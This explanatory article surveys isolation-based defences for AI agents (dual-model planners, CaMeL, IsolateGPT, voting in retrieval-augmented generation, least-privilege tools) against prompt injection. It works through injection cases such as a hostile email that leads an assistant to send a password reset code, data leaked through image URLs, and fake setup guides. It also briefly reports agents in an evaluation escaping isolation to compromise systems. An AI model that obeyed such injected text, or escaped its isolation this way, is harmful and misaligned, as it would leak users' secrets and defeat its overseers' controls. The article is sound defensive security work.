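# Isolated threads, scoped models and restricted outputs as a safety architecture for AI systems

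## What a partitioned AI system is

A partitioned AI system is split into parts that each see only some of the inputs, can take only some of the actions and pass on their results in a restricted form. The parts may well be copies of the same language model with different permissions. Designers mostly split systems to protect them from hostile text, because a model that reads everything and can do everything will sometimes follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email or web page. Some designers also hope the same restrictions will contain a model whose own goals have gone wrong, but most of the evidence so far concerns hostile text.

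### Models, tools and the agent loop

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. Apart from what training left in its weights, the only information the model has is the text in its context window. The window is limited in length and holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added.

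A model on its own only produces text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs on the model's behalf, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. In the prompt, the developer instructs the model to output a line beginning "action:search_email" whenever it needs to search the user's email. A program finds that line in the output, runs the search it specifies and puts the results into the next prompt. The model then either writes another such line or finishes with an answer. This cycle is the agent loop, and a model running inside one is an agent. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition, which also fits commercial products such as Claude Code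 and Gemini CLI that work through large code repositories.

The model can act on the mailbox only by outputting text that describes an action, which other software then performs or blocks. Partitioned designs depend on this separation between describing an action and performing it.

### Why a document can take over a model

The weak point of the loop is the step where results go into the next prompt. Jacob and colleagues write this step as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The model receives a single string, and nothing in it forces the model to treat the data differently from the prompt. In their example, p is an instruction to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it. The report, d, describes an insecure hash function and also contains a request to create a file called backdoor.py. The model's reply begins with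 the plan to create that file. This is prompt injection, which is text in a document, page or message that a model wrongly follows as an instruction.

Other fields have had the same flaw and fixed it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes how telephone switches once took commands over the same channel that carried callers' voices, so whistling into the handset could control the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this where programmers use them, because the database engine never treats the typed text as a command.

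A language model has no obvious place for such a divider. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the model only predicts the "next token" and does not distinguish data from instructions. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can wrap untrusted text in markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. But according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers.

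An agent often ought to take direction from what it reads, a difficulty the telephone engineers never faced. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a typical example in which a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message with the information the sender wants. The user is asking for a stranger's email to shape what the assistant does next. If the assistant had to ignore every request in an email, it could not do the task.

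In October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails containing hidden instructions. The emails were designed to target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### One hostile email

The following example of the danger is adapted from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). Alice has an assistant that arranges meetings by email. It can read her inbox and calendar and send messages, and she has authorised it to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant also holds a password reset code left over from another task. All of this is in one context.

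Suppose a stranger writes to ask Alice for a meeting on Thursday. Her assistant checks the calendar and replies with her free hours, as she wanted. Now suppose the stranger is an attacker and writes only "send your calendar". If the assistant complies, it has obeyed an injected instruction, but the attacker has gained nothing they couldn't have got by asking for a meeting. Dongol therefore accepts this disclosure, although the assistant has, strictly speaking, gone beyond what Alice authorised.

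Then the attacker adds a line telling the model to include the reset code too. The context now holds Alice's instruction, her calendar, the code and the attacker's sentence, all as tokens in one sequence. The model writes a call to the send tool with the code in the message body, which it would not have done for a genuine meeting request. The surrounding program detects the call and runs it, and the attacker can use the code to set a new password on Alice's account.

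*Whispers in the Machine* (2024) tests nearly the same scenario. A user asks an agent to summarise the latest email, which contains instructions to open a file in cloud storage. The file holds a four-digit password, and the attack succeeds if the agent emails the password out. The test explicitly instructs the agent to keep passwords secret, but this instruction sits in the same context as the attacker's, so it should not be relied on heavily.

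Removing the send tool would not stop every leak. Willison describes an injection that makes the assistant display an image whose web address contains the stolen data. The user's program fetches the image automatically, and its request carries the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything.

### Four restrictions

A partitioned version of Alice's assistant would handle the stranger's email in a separate thread. A thread is one run of a model with its own context, and it shares text with other runs only through a defined channel. If the reset code is not in that thread's context, the model reading the email cannot copy it into a reply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for describing agents, in which a program controls context with one operation that forks a conversation and another that clears it.

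The model in each thread would also be a scoped model, an instance that holds only the data, tools and permissions its task needs. Reading an email requires no tools. Looking up free hours requires the calendar, but not the mailbox or the code.

The reading thread has to pass on some information for Alice to get her meeting. A restricted output role is a rule that a part of the system may answer only in a set form, such as yes or no, a number in a range, or one item from a list. Here the reading thread might report whether the email asks for a meeting, on which weekday and for how many minutes. The sentence about the reset code does not fit into any of those fields. An attacker can still get the thread to give a false answer in the allowed form, such as reporting a meeting request where there was none. Jacob and colleagues leave attacks by false information out of their threat model for this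 kind of design.

The fields travel over a logged channel, which is the only permitted path between two parts. The system records every message on this channel so that software or a person can check it. The four restrictions depend heavily on each other. If the reading thread may pass a free-text summary to the thread that sends email, the separate contexts achieve little, because the summary can include the injected sentence.

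In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for such failures at five boundaries: between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the wider environment. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often share one structural cause, a loss of isolation at some boundary, and that it is useful to ask where the loss first occurred. This scheme for sorting the literature helps with diagnosis, but it does not itself show that restoring the boundary would have stopped the attack.

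### The monitor and what it must catch

Something outside the model has to enforce its restrictions, because writing "you have no access to the mailbox" in a prompt does not block access. In these designs, the runtime monitor does this. It is ordinary software that allows or refuses each action according to a policy. In Dongol's architecture, every tool call, including reads, goes through the monitor, which keeps track of what has happened so far. It can, for example, withdraw the send tool as soon as the agent has read untrusted text.

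That rule would be useless for Alice, since her assistant has to send a reply after reading a stranger's email. Dongol acknowledges that a monitor refusing every call would pass his security test, so somebody has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the parts, the policy and the monitor (traditionally called a reference monitor). If the system labels data by how secret it is or how trustworthy its source is, the components that handle those labels are also included. The language model is excluded, so the security argument cannot rely on any assumptions about the model's behavior. The monitor must withstand any request the model sends, much as an operating system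 must handle any call from a hostile program.

All this works only under complete mediation, which means that the monitor checks every action before it takes effect and nothing can bypass it. The image trick shows how easily a team can overlook a bypass. They could put Alice's send tool behind a strict monitor but forget that her chat window loads images automatically.

Even perfect mediation enforces only the policy as written. If Alice's policy lets the assistant send email to anyone who asks for a meeting and doesn't restrict the contents, the monitor will approve an email containing the reset code. The position paper acknowledges this limit and lists checking policies against users' real intentions as an open research problem.

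### Origins in computer security

These ideas predate language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed eight design principles, including complete mediation, because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Least privilege, another of the eight, means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Scoped models apply this principle directly. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, which is a good reason to leave a neural network out of the trusted computing base. Least common mechanism means minimizing what users share, because anything shared is a potential path for information between them. A context window that contains both Alice's secrets and a stranger's email is a clear example of such a path.

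They were less enthusiastic about logging. A reliable record of a compromise can sometimes replace prevention, they wrote, but computer systems seldom relied on such records because a clever attacker can undo them. They also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) partitioned the server side of OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, into a small privileged monitor and an unprivileged process that handles all the network traffic. When the unprivileged process needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request of a fixed type, and the monitor checks whether that request is allowed at that stage of the login. If it isn't, the monitor shuts down. The unprivileged process can request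 signatures made with the server's private key but never receives the key itself. After the split, about two thirds of the source code ran without privilege, and the speed barely changed. The design would have limited the damage from several previously discovered security holes in OpenSSH, including one in a third-party compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught.

Willison extended partitioning to language models in April 2023, when he proposed an assistant made of two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

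The older work carries over imperfectly to AI agents. OpenSSH does one job, so its developers could list in advance every request its unprivileged half would need to make. An agent's job changes with each user request, and the permissions it needs change too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as one of the main obstacles to reusing the classical designs.

### An outside attacker and a misaligned model

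In Alice's case, the danger comes from an outsider who writes part of the input. Her assistant would not have mailed the code without the hostile email. But an assistant could conceivably send the code without such an email, because it misjudges what a helpful reply contains or because training has given it aims that its developers did not intend.

Which defences are worth having depends on whether the danger comes from untrusted text or from the model itself. Many partitioned designs protect the planner, the model that decides which actions to take, by keeping untrusted text out of its context. That makes sense if the planner behaves well whenever only its user has instructed it. If the planner's own aims or judgement are at fault, a clean context won't correct them. A monitor is more useful here because it blocks a forbidden email whatever led the model to write it, but it can block only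 actions that somebody thought to forbid.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets requirements that apply whether a prohibited action stems from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. Its case studies are about external attackers, but it also cites an incident in which OpenAI's own agents were the attackers. The agents were running in internal evaluations with some safeguards reduced. They used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and they compromised systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself.

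In a jailbreak, someone tries to persuade a model to ignore its safety training. Jacob and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection, which targets the task the model has been given.

### Measuring utility and attack success

Researchers judge defences by utility, the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They usually measure both in AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment introduced with 97 user tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 pairs, and the four settings together give 629. One of the workspace goals is to send the user's Facebook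 security code to the attacker, which is close to Alice's situation.

AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. The other two are measured over pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Fixed code decides each case by checking the final state of the simulated environment, such as whether an email was sent. AgentDojo does not use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

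A low attack success rate means little without a measure of how many tasks the agent completes, since an agent that does nothing also scores zero. A low rate can also reflect a model's incompetence. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection had worked. In their tests, models solved under 66 percent of tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25 percent of cases, but those models have long been superseded.

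The benchmark is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers. The benchmark's attacks all come from outsiders, so a good score is not evidence about a model with bad aims. Dongol observes that a finite set of attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds.

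Alice's meeting assistant would be among the harder cases for a defence, because it must both read and send email, and those tools are also sufficient for the attack. In 17 percent of the original pairs, the user's task likewise requires all the tools the attack needs, so removing unneeded tools does not help. AgentDyn, a newer test that *StepGuard* (2026) runs alongside AgentDojo, includes longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defence that blocks them all will fail the user.

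## Isolated threads and who may read untrusted text

Alice's assistant needs to read and send email, but its designer can put the two abilities in different threads. The best-known designs separate the model that plans from the model that reads. Others give each app or document its own thread, which protects against different attacks.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison's design pairs a planner that has tools, which he calls the privileged model, with a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. He assumes the quarantined model may "go rogue at any moment". A third part, the controller, is ordinary software that carries messages between the user and the two models, runs the tools and stores what they return.

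The controller never shows untrusted text to the planner. If the planner requests the latest email, the controller fetches it, stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name to the planner. The planner can then request "summarise VAR1". The controller replaces the name with the email text, sends the request to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The planner can have VAR2 shown to the user or passed to a tool without seeing its contents.

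Suppose Alice asks her assistant to answer the latest email with her free hours on the day it mentions. The work would go like this:

1. The planner requests the latest email, and the controller stores it as VAR1.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model which day VAR1 mentions, and the controller stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The planner asks the calendar tool for Alice's free hours on VAR2, and the controller stores them as VAR3.
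4. The planner tells the send tool to mail VAR3 to the sender of VAR1.

The quarantined model reads the attacker's line about the reset code in step 2. It may well follow that line, but it has no send tool and the code is not in its context. It can only put something false or useless into VAR2. If it answers "Friday" where the email says Thursday, Alice's reply lists her hours for the wrong day. If it copies the attacker's whole sentence into VAR2, the sentence goes to the calendar tool, which cannot parse it as a date. The hidden line never reaches the planner, so it cannot make the planner call a tool. Dongol has since set out this property formally.

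This protection depends on free text never returning to the planner. Willison allows one exception, for an answer from a fixed list of categories that the controller can check. He worried that developers would accidentally break the rule as they added features, and a later experiment shows how much damage that could do. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's attacks against several agents built on GPT-4o. An ordinary agent that read everything carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases, while an agent that kept every untrusted field in a variable never did. With no other checks in place, 21 attacks succeeded against a version that had a quarantined model and a tool for opening variables, whose planner was free to open a variable and read the hostile text inside.

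The pattern also fails to protect against attacks that work through the user. The planner treats everything the user types as trusted, so if Alice pastes a hostile email into her request, the planner treats the email as her own words. The controller also shows her text written by the quarantined model. Willison imagines a reply that urges the user to copy a block of encoded text into a form on a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. The block contains the user's private data, and isolating the planner does not stop the user from pasting it.

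### CaMeL and the plan as a program

Willison's planner makes one request at a time. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the planner writes the entire plan as a program before any tool runs. It uses a restricted version of the programming language Python, and an interpreter, which is again ordinary software, carries out the program. A call to the quarantined model looks like a call to any other function. If Alice asked her assistant to deal with a possible meeting request, the plan might be:

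```
email = get_latest_email()
wants_meeting = ask_quarantined("Does this ask for a meeting?", email, yes_or_no)
if wants_meeting:
    day = ask_quarantined("Which weekday?", email, weekday)
    hours = get_free_hours(day)
    send_email(to=email.sender, body=hours)
```

Unlike the four steps above, this program contains a decision. The interpreter makes it by checking wants_meeting, which records whether the email asked for a meeting, so the planner never needs that information.

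A program's control flow is which actions run and in what order, and its data flow is which values those actions use. Writing the program in advance protects the control flow, because a hostile email cannot add a line to the program, but the data flow is still open to attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short plan in which the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Anyone who can post a false address for Bob in the channel may be able to redirect the message, even though the plan still runs as written. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its source and its permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call.

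A tool-call argument is safer if the user supplied it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The planner can write John Doe's address into the plan, so hostile text in a calendar entry could corrupt the body of the email but not change who receives it.

Software can also check a complete plan before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues convert a CaMeL plan into a model of every path it could take, then test rules against that model. In one of their examples, an agent that helps a security team must get the incident response team's approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If some path breaks the rule, their software describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would discover the problem only when it reached the forbidden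 step, after making all the earlier model calls. Because the check assumes that every loop might repeat any number of times, it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### A separate context for each app

CaMeL separates planning from reading, while *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps from one another. It addresses assistants that support apps from outside developers. Such an assistant loads a plain-language description of each app into a single context, along with the user's data and past conversations. A ride-hailing app's description could include an instruction to inflate a rival's fare whenever the user compares prices.

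Apps can also interfere with each other without an attacker. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a user installs a fiction-writing app whose description includes an instruction to be imaginative, then a symptom-diagnosis app whose description includes an instruction to be objective. With both descriptions in one context, the model may apply either instruction to the wrong request.

IsolateGPT gives every app its own instance of the model, with its own context. A central hub routes each user request to the right app. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, its request goes through the hub in a defined format, and the user must approve it. Wu and colleagues compared this with an assistant they built without isolation, using standard test requests that involved no apps, one app or several apps working together. The isolated version could do everything the other could. For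 about three quarters of the requests, isolation added less than 30 percent to the running time.

An isolated app may still read hostile text and act on it. In IsolateGPT, the model instance that reads Alice's email also operates her email app. Password reset codes usually arrive by email, so the code, the attacker's message and the send tool could all be in the same app, and isolating apps from each other would not separate them. The dual-model pattern is instead vulnerable to hostile apps. Its planner reads the descriptions of tools, so Costa and colleagues assume that these are trustworthy, but a malicious app could put instructions for the planner in its description. A designer worried about both hostile emails and hostile apps would need both app isolation and the dual-model pattern.

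### Voting across isolated threads

If several documents answer the same question, a designer can put each in its own thread and compare the results. This suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context before it answers. Normally all the passages share one context, so a single hostile passage can include an instruction to ignore the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and then combines the answers.

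A simple vote shows why the separation helps. Suppose ten threads each read one web page and return the name of the highest mountain. Seven return Everest and three return Fuji, so Everest leads by four votes. An attacker who takes over one of the seven pages can switch that thread's answer, but Everest still wins by 6 to 4. With two pages the attacker can force a tie, and with three, Fuji wins by 6 to 4. Each switched thread takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by two. A lead of m votes therefore survives k corrupted threads if 2k is less than m.

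Counting votes is harder when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's two methods extracts keywords from each thread's response and counts how many threads produced each keyword. A page that repeats "Fuji" a thousand times adds only one to that keyword's count. The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any of the pages. In the other method, each thread assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds these up across threads before picking each token. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, each thread can add at most 1 to any token's total.

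These limits let Xiang and colleagues calculate a worst case instead of relying on the attacks they thought of. For some questions, they can certify that the answer will be correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of hostile passages stays below a set limit. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and they could certify 38 percent. Ordinary RAG answered 69 percent correctly, with none certified. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. The models were small or old, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the counting argument holds for any model.

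Most of these tests allowed one hostile passage among ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later design that combines results from several subsets of the retrieved texts, has a similar default of one poisoned text in eight. Voting fails when there are many more hostile passages than the margin allows. Xiang and colleagues point out that once hostile passages outnumber the useful ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

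Voting doesn't help Alice, who has only one email to go on. Isolation can still limit the damage when each document concerns a separate matter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate thread reads each file and reports only whether it is a relevant invoice. A hostile file can get itself sent to accounting, but it can't influence what the other threads report.

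### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that never reads untrusted text. Costa and colleagues define the boundary by describing a task as a request, a list of tools and a set D of states that the user's data might be in, such as every possible content of a mailbox. Let S(d) be the set of all action sequences that would solve the task if the data were in state d. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence appears in S(d) for every d in D:

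⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. The definition matches their examples only if an argument such as "the result of the first call" counts as the same argument whatever that result is.

Reading the top three emails and sending them to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, since the same two calls work for any mailbox. Summarising the emails first only adds a call to the quarantined model, so the task stays data-independent. If the user instead asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, the right actions depend on the emails' contents, so no single sequence of calls works for every mailbox.

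The meeting task is still feasible because it has only two cases, and the planner can prepare for both. In CaMeL, the planner writes an "if" statement into the program. Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time instead. Its planner can use the quarantined model to check for a meeting request and return a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

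Another of their examples is "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". On Monday the list might tell the assistant to pay a plumber, and on Tuesday to book a train. The planner receives the same sentence on both days, so it has no basis for writing different plans, even though the correct actions have nothing in common. It cannot prepare a branch for every task a person might list. A more intelligent planner would have the same problem, because the information it needs is in text it is not allowed to read. If the designer lets it read the list, anyone who can add an item can give it instructions.

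Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into these classes and measured how many tasks three GPT-4o agents completed with no attack and no other security checks:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, but needs a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
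| Completed by an ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Completed with untrusted fields in variables | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Completed by Fides | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |

The agent that let no attack through completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks as the ordinary one. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which isolation is supposed to prevent. But the classes predict the results only roughly. The agent with variables but no quarantined model completed 43 percent of the travel tasks, though in theory it should have completed none. It could still read any field that AgentDojo's attacks never touch, which probably explains some of these successes. Fides also failed some tasks for more ordinary reasons, such as GPT-4o mixing up variable names.

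### Planning for an unseen screen

Computer-use agents seem especially unsuited to planning in advance. They work by looking at the screen and clicking, and they normally choose each click after seeing what the last one did. An isolated planner cannot look at the screen, because it might show a hostile web page or advertisement. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless adapted CaMeL to computer use in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes one long program meant to cover everything the screen might show.

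The program repeats a cycle of observing, verifying and acting. A quarantined vision model first describes the screen. A quarantined language model then compares the description with a guess the planner wrote into the program, such as "a cookie popup is visible". The interpreter chooses a branch based on the result and clicks at coordinates the vision model supplies. Nothing goes back to the planner, so an attacker cannot add a new action, but a fake cookie notice can still steer the program into a branch that suits the attacker.

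Planning for so many possibilities makes the programs very long. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 52 lines of code, with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software such as Chrome and LibreOffice, average 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that don't run on any given occasion, but they are worth including. On a set of 60 tasks, isolated agents with a generic prompt and no verification step solved 11 within three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

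Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. This is a pass@5 figure, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks in one attempt each. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 62 of those (56.9 percent) within five attempts, but only 31 (28.4 percent) in a single attempt. Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the best attempt afterwards, and Foerster and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. On a real computer, a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

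The comparison has other weaknesses. To save time and money, the researchers stopped the unprotected Claude agent after 15 steps, and it scored 37.7 percent on OSWorld instead of the published 58.1 percent with 50 steps. The loss in performance from isolation would probably look larger against the stronger baseline. On the other hand, they chose the 109 tasks because the unprotected agent had just solved them, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second run.

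They also report an improvement of up to 19 percent for small open models. UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters, completed 24.4 percent of tasks without isolation and 29.0 percent with it, but the isolated version had three attempts and the other had one. With a single attempt, counted the same way, the isolated version scored 22.0 percent, slightly worse than without isolation.

Results depended much more on the planner than on the vision model. CaMeL-NOVA's pass@5 scores on the same 60 tasks were within 3.3 points of each other with three very different vision models. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the two weakest solved 4 each. All nine date from 2025, so newer planners may well do better without any change to the design. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times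 as many, because its planner rereads the whole history at every step.

Better planners can anticipate more, but some tasks require exploration. In one OSWorld task, the agent must browse the natural products database, starting from drugs.com. It has to open a page about drugs and medications, find the list of drug categories and choose natural products from it. The site's search results don't mention natural products in their titles. Most people would find the page by clicking around, but the planner has to guess the route before any part of the system has seen the site. Foerster and colleagues made such tasks easier by adding general advice on navigating websites to the planner's prompt. They suggest that training a planner on similar tasks would make more such tasks predictable.

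### What separate threads still share

Each thread has its own context, but threads that run the same model share its weights, so a sentence that fools one thread will probably fool any other that reads it. RobustRAG can tolerate this because each hostile page reaches only one group's thread, but it does not protect against a fault in the model itself. If training has given the model a false belief or an aim that its developers did not intend, all ten threads may have it, and a unanimous vote is then poor evidence that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues assume for IsolateGPT that the model and the system hosting it are trustworthy and have no intent to harm the user.

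Designers can use different models for different threads. Foerster and colleagues suggest using a proprietary model for planning and an open one running on the user's computer for reading the screen, which also keeps private information on the screen from the planner's provider. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they can still make some of the same mistakes.

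Threads often share a machine as well. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how cloud services process requests from different customers together and reuse stored computation when prompts begin with the same text. This saves money, but it can affect how quickly an answer arrives, and researchers have used such timing differences to infer what other customers' prompts contained. A quarantined model with no tools has no obvious way to time anything, so an attack like this is more likely to come from another customer of the same service. Some organisations, especially in finance, healthcare and government, run the weights in an environment that they control or audit themselves. That can keep other customers off the machine, but the organisation's own planner and quarantined model may still share it.

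## Scoped models and their permissions

The thread that reads Alice's email has no tools, but some part of her assistant still has to look up her free hours and send a reply. Besides keeping contexts separate, the designer has to decide which data a model instance holds, which tools it can call, with which arguments and for how long. Under the principle of least privilege, the instance should get no more than its job requires.

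### What a permission covers

Alice's calendar tool could return her free hours on one day without her appointment titles. The model writing the reply would need that tool and the send tool, but no tool for searching or deleting mail. The send tool could accept only one recipient, the person who wrote to her. All these permissions could expire once the reply is sent, so that an attacker cannot exploit them through a later email.

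Most agents have far more freedom than a scoped model. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that an agent can by default call any tool at any time, even after reading an attacker's text. Operating systems instead put less trusted programs in compartments with fewer rights.

An instruction such as "never email a password" doesn't remove the model's permission to send email, so the model can still write the forbidden call. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Qishuai Jing, 2026) tested how well an instruction works alone by prompting Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Jing reports that 94.7 percent of attempts to disguise a dangerous command succeeded, but this overstates how often the instruction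 failed. Jing assumed that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request, so a model that obeyed the prompt and asked for approval still counted as having executed the command. The models' inconsistent answers are better evidence that an instruction alone is unreliable. Even with the randomness setting at zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time.

### The confused deputy

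A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The attacker in Alice's case cannot open her mailbox or send email from her account. Her assistant can do both, so the attacker writes to the assistant. When the assistant calls the send tool, the tool checks whether the assistant is allowed to send email. It is, so the call passes even though Alice never wanted the reset code sent.

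OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams must also verify whom the agent is acting for. That is hard with a language model. Kim and colleagues note that every token in the context can influence the next action, so a tool call carries no reliable record of whose request produced it.

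An attacker doesn't always need to override the user's instructions with hidden ones. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide, whose commands download and run the attacker's script. By following the guide, the agent is doing what the user asked.

Kim and colleagues respond by splitting the agent in two. A trusted agent handles trusted data, and an untrusted agent with fewer privileges handles the rest. The trusted agent refers to untrusted data by an ID, much as Willison's planner uses variables, and such data must pass further checks before it can reach a privileged tool. On AgentDojo, the design raised the share of tasks completed securely from 27.84 to 55.67 percent, and none of the attacks succeeded.

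### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. In one of his examples, an attacker emails Willison's assistant and claims that Willison wants his password reset emails forwarded to the attacker and then deleted.

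Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Because [C] includes changing state, the rule also covers an injected command to delete files, whereas the lethal trifecta is about stealing data. Meta took the rule's name from a Chromium browser policy that forbids combining untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege.

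Alice's assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, has access to her calendar and the reset code, and sends replies. Meta's post discusses a very similar email assistant, and the post's remedies show what Alice would lose by removing each property.

Without [A], the assistant would read email only from people she trusts. Her friends could still arrange meetings, but strangers could not, even though she had authorised the assistant to answer anyone. An attacker who took over a friend's account would also get past the restriction.

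Without [B], the assistant could acknowledge a request but couldn't say when Alice was free. It would be better for her if the designer removed access to the mailbox and the reset code but kept access to her free hours, which she already gives to anyone who asks for a meeting. This still breaks the rule if the calendar counts as private data, but an attacker gains very little if the assistant can reply only to the sender.

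Without [C], it could send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checked the draft. Alice would have to handle every stranger's request herself, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

Some agents can change configuration partway through a task. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access but no private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch must be one-way. Switching would not help Alice, because her assistant has to send its reply after looking at her calendar.

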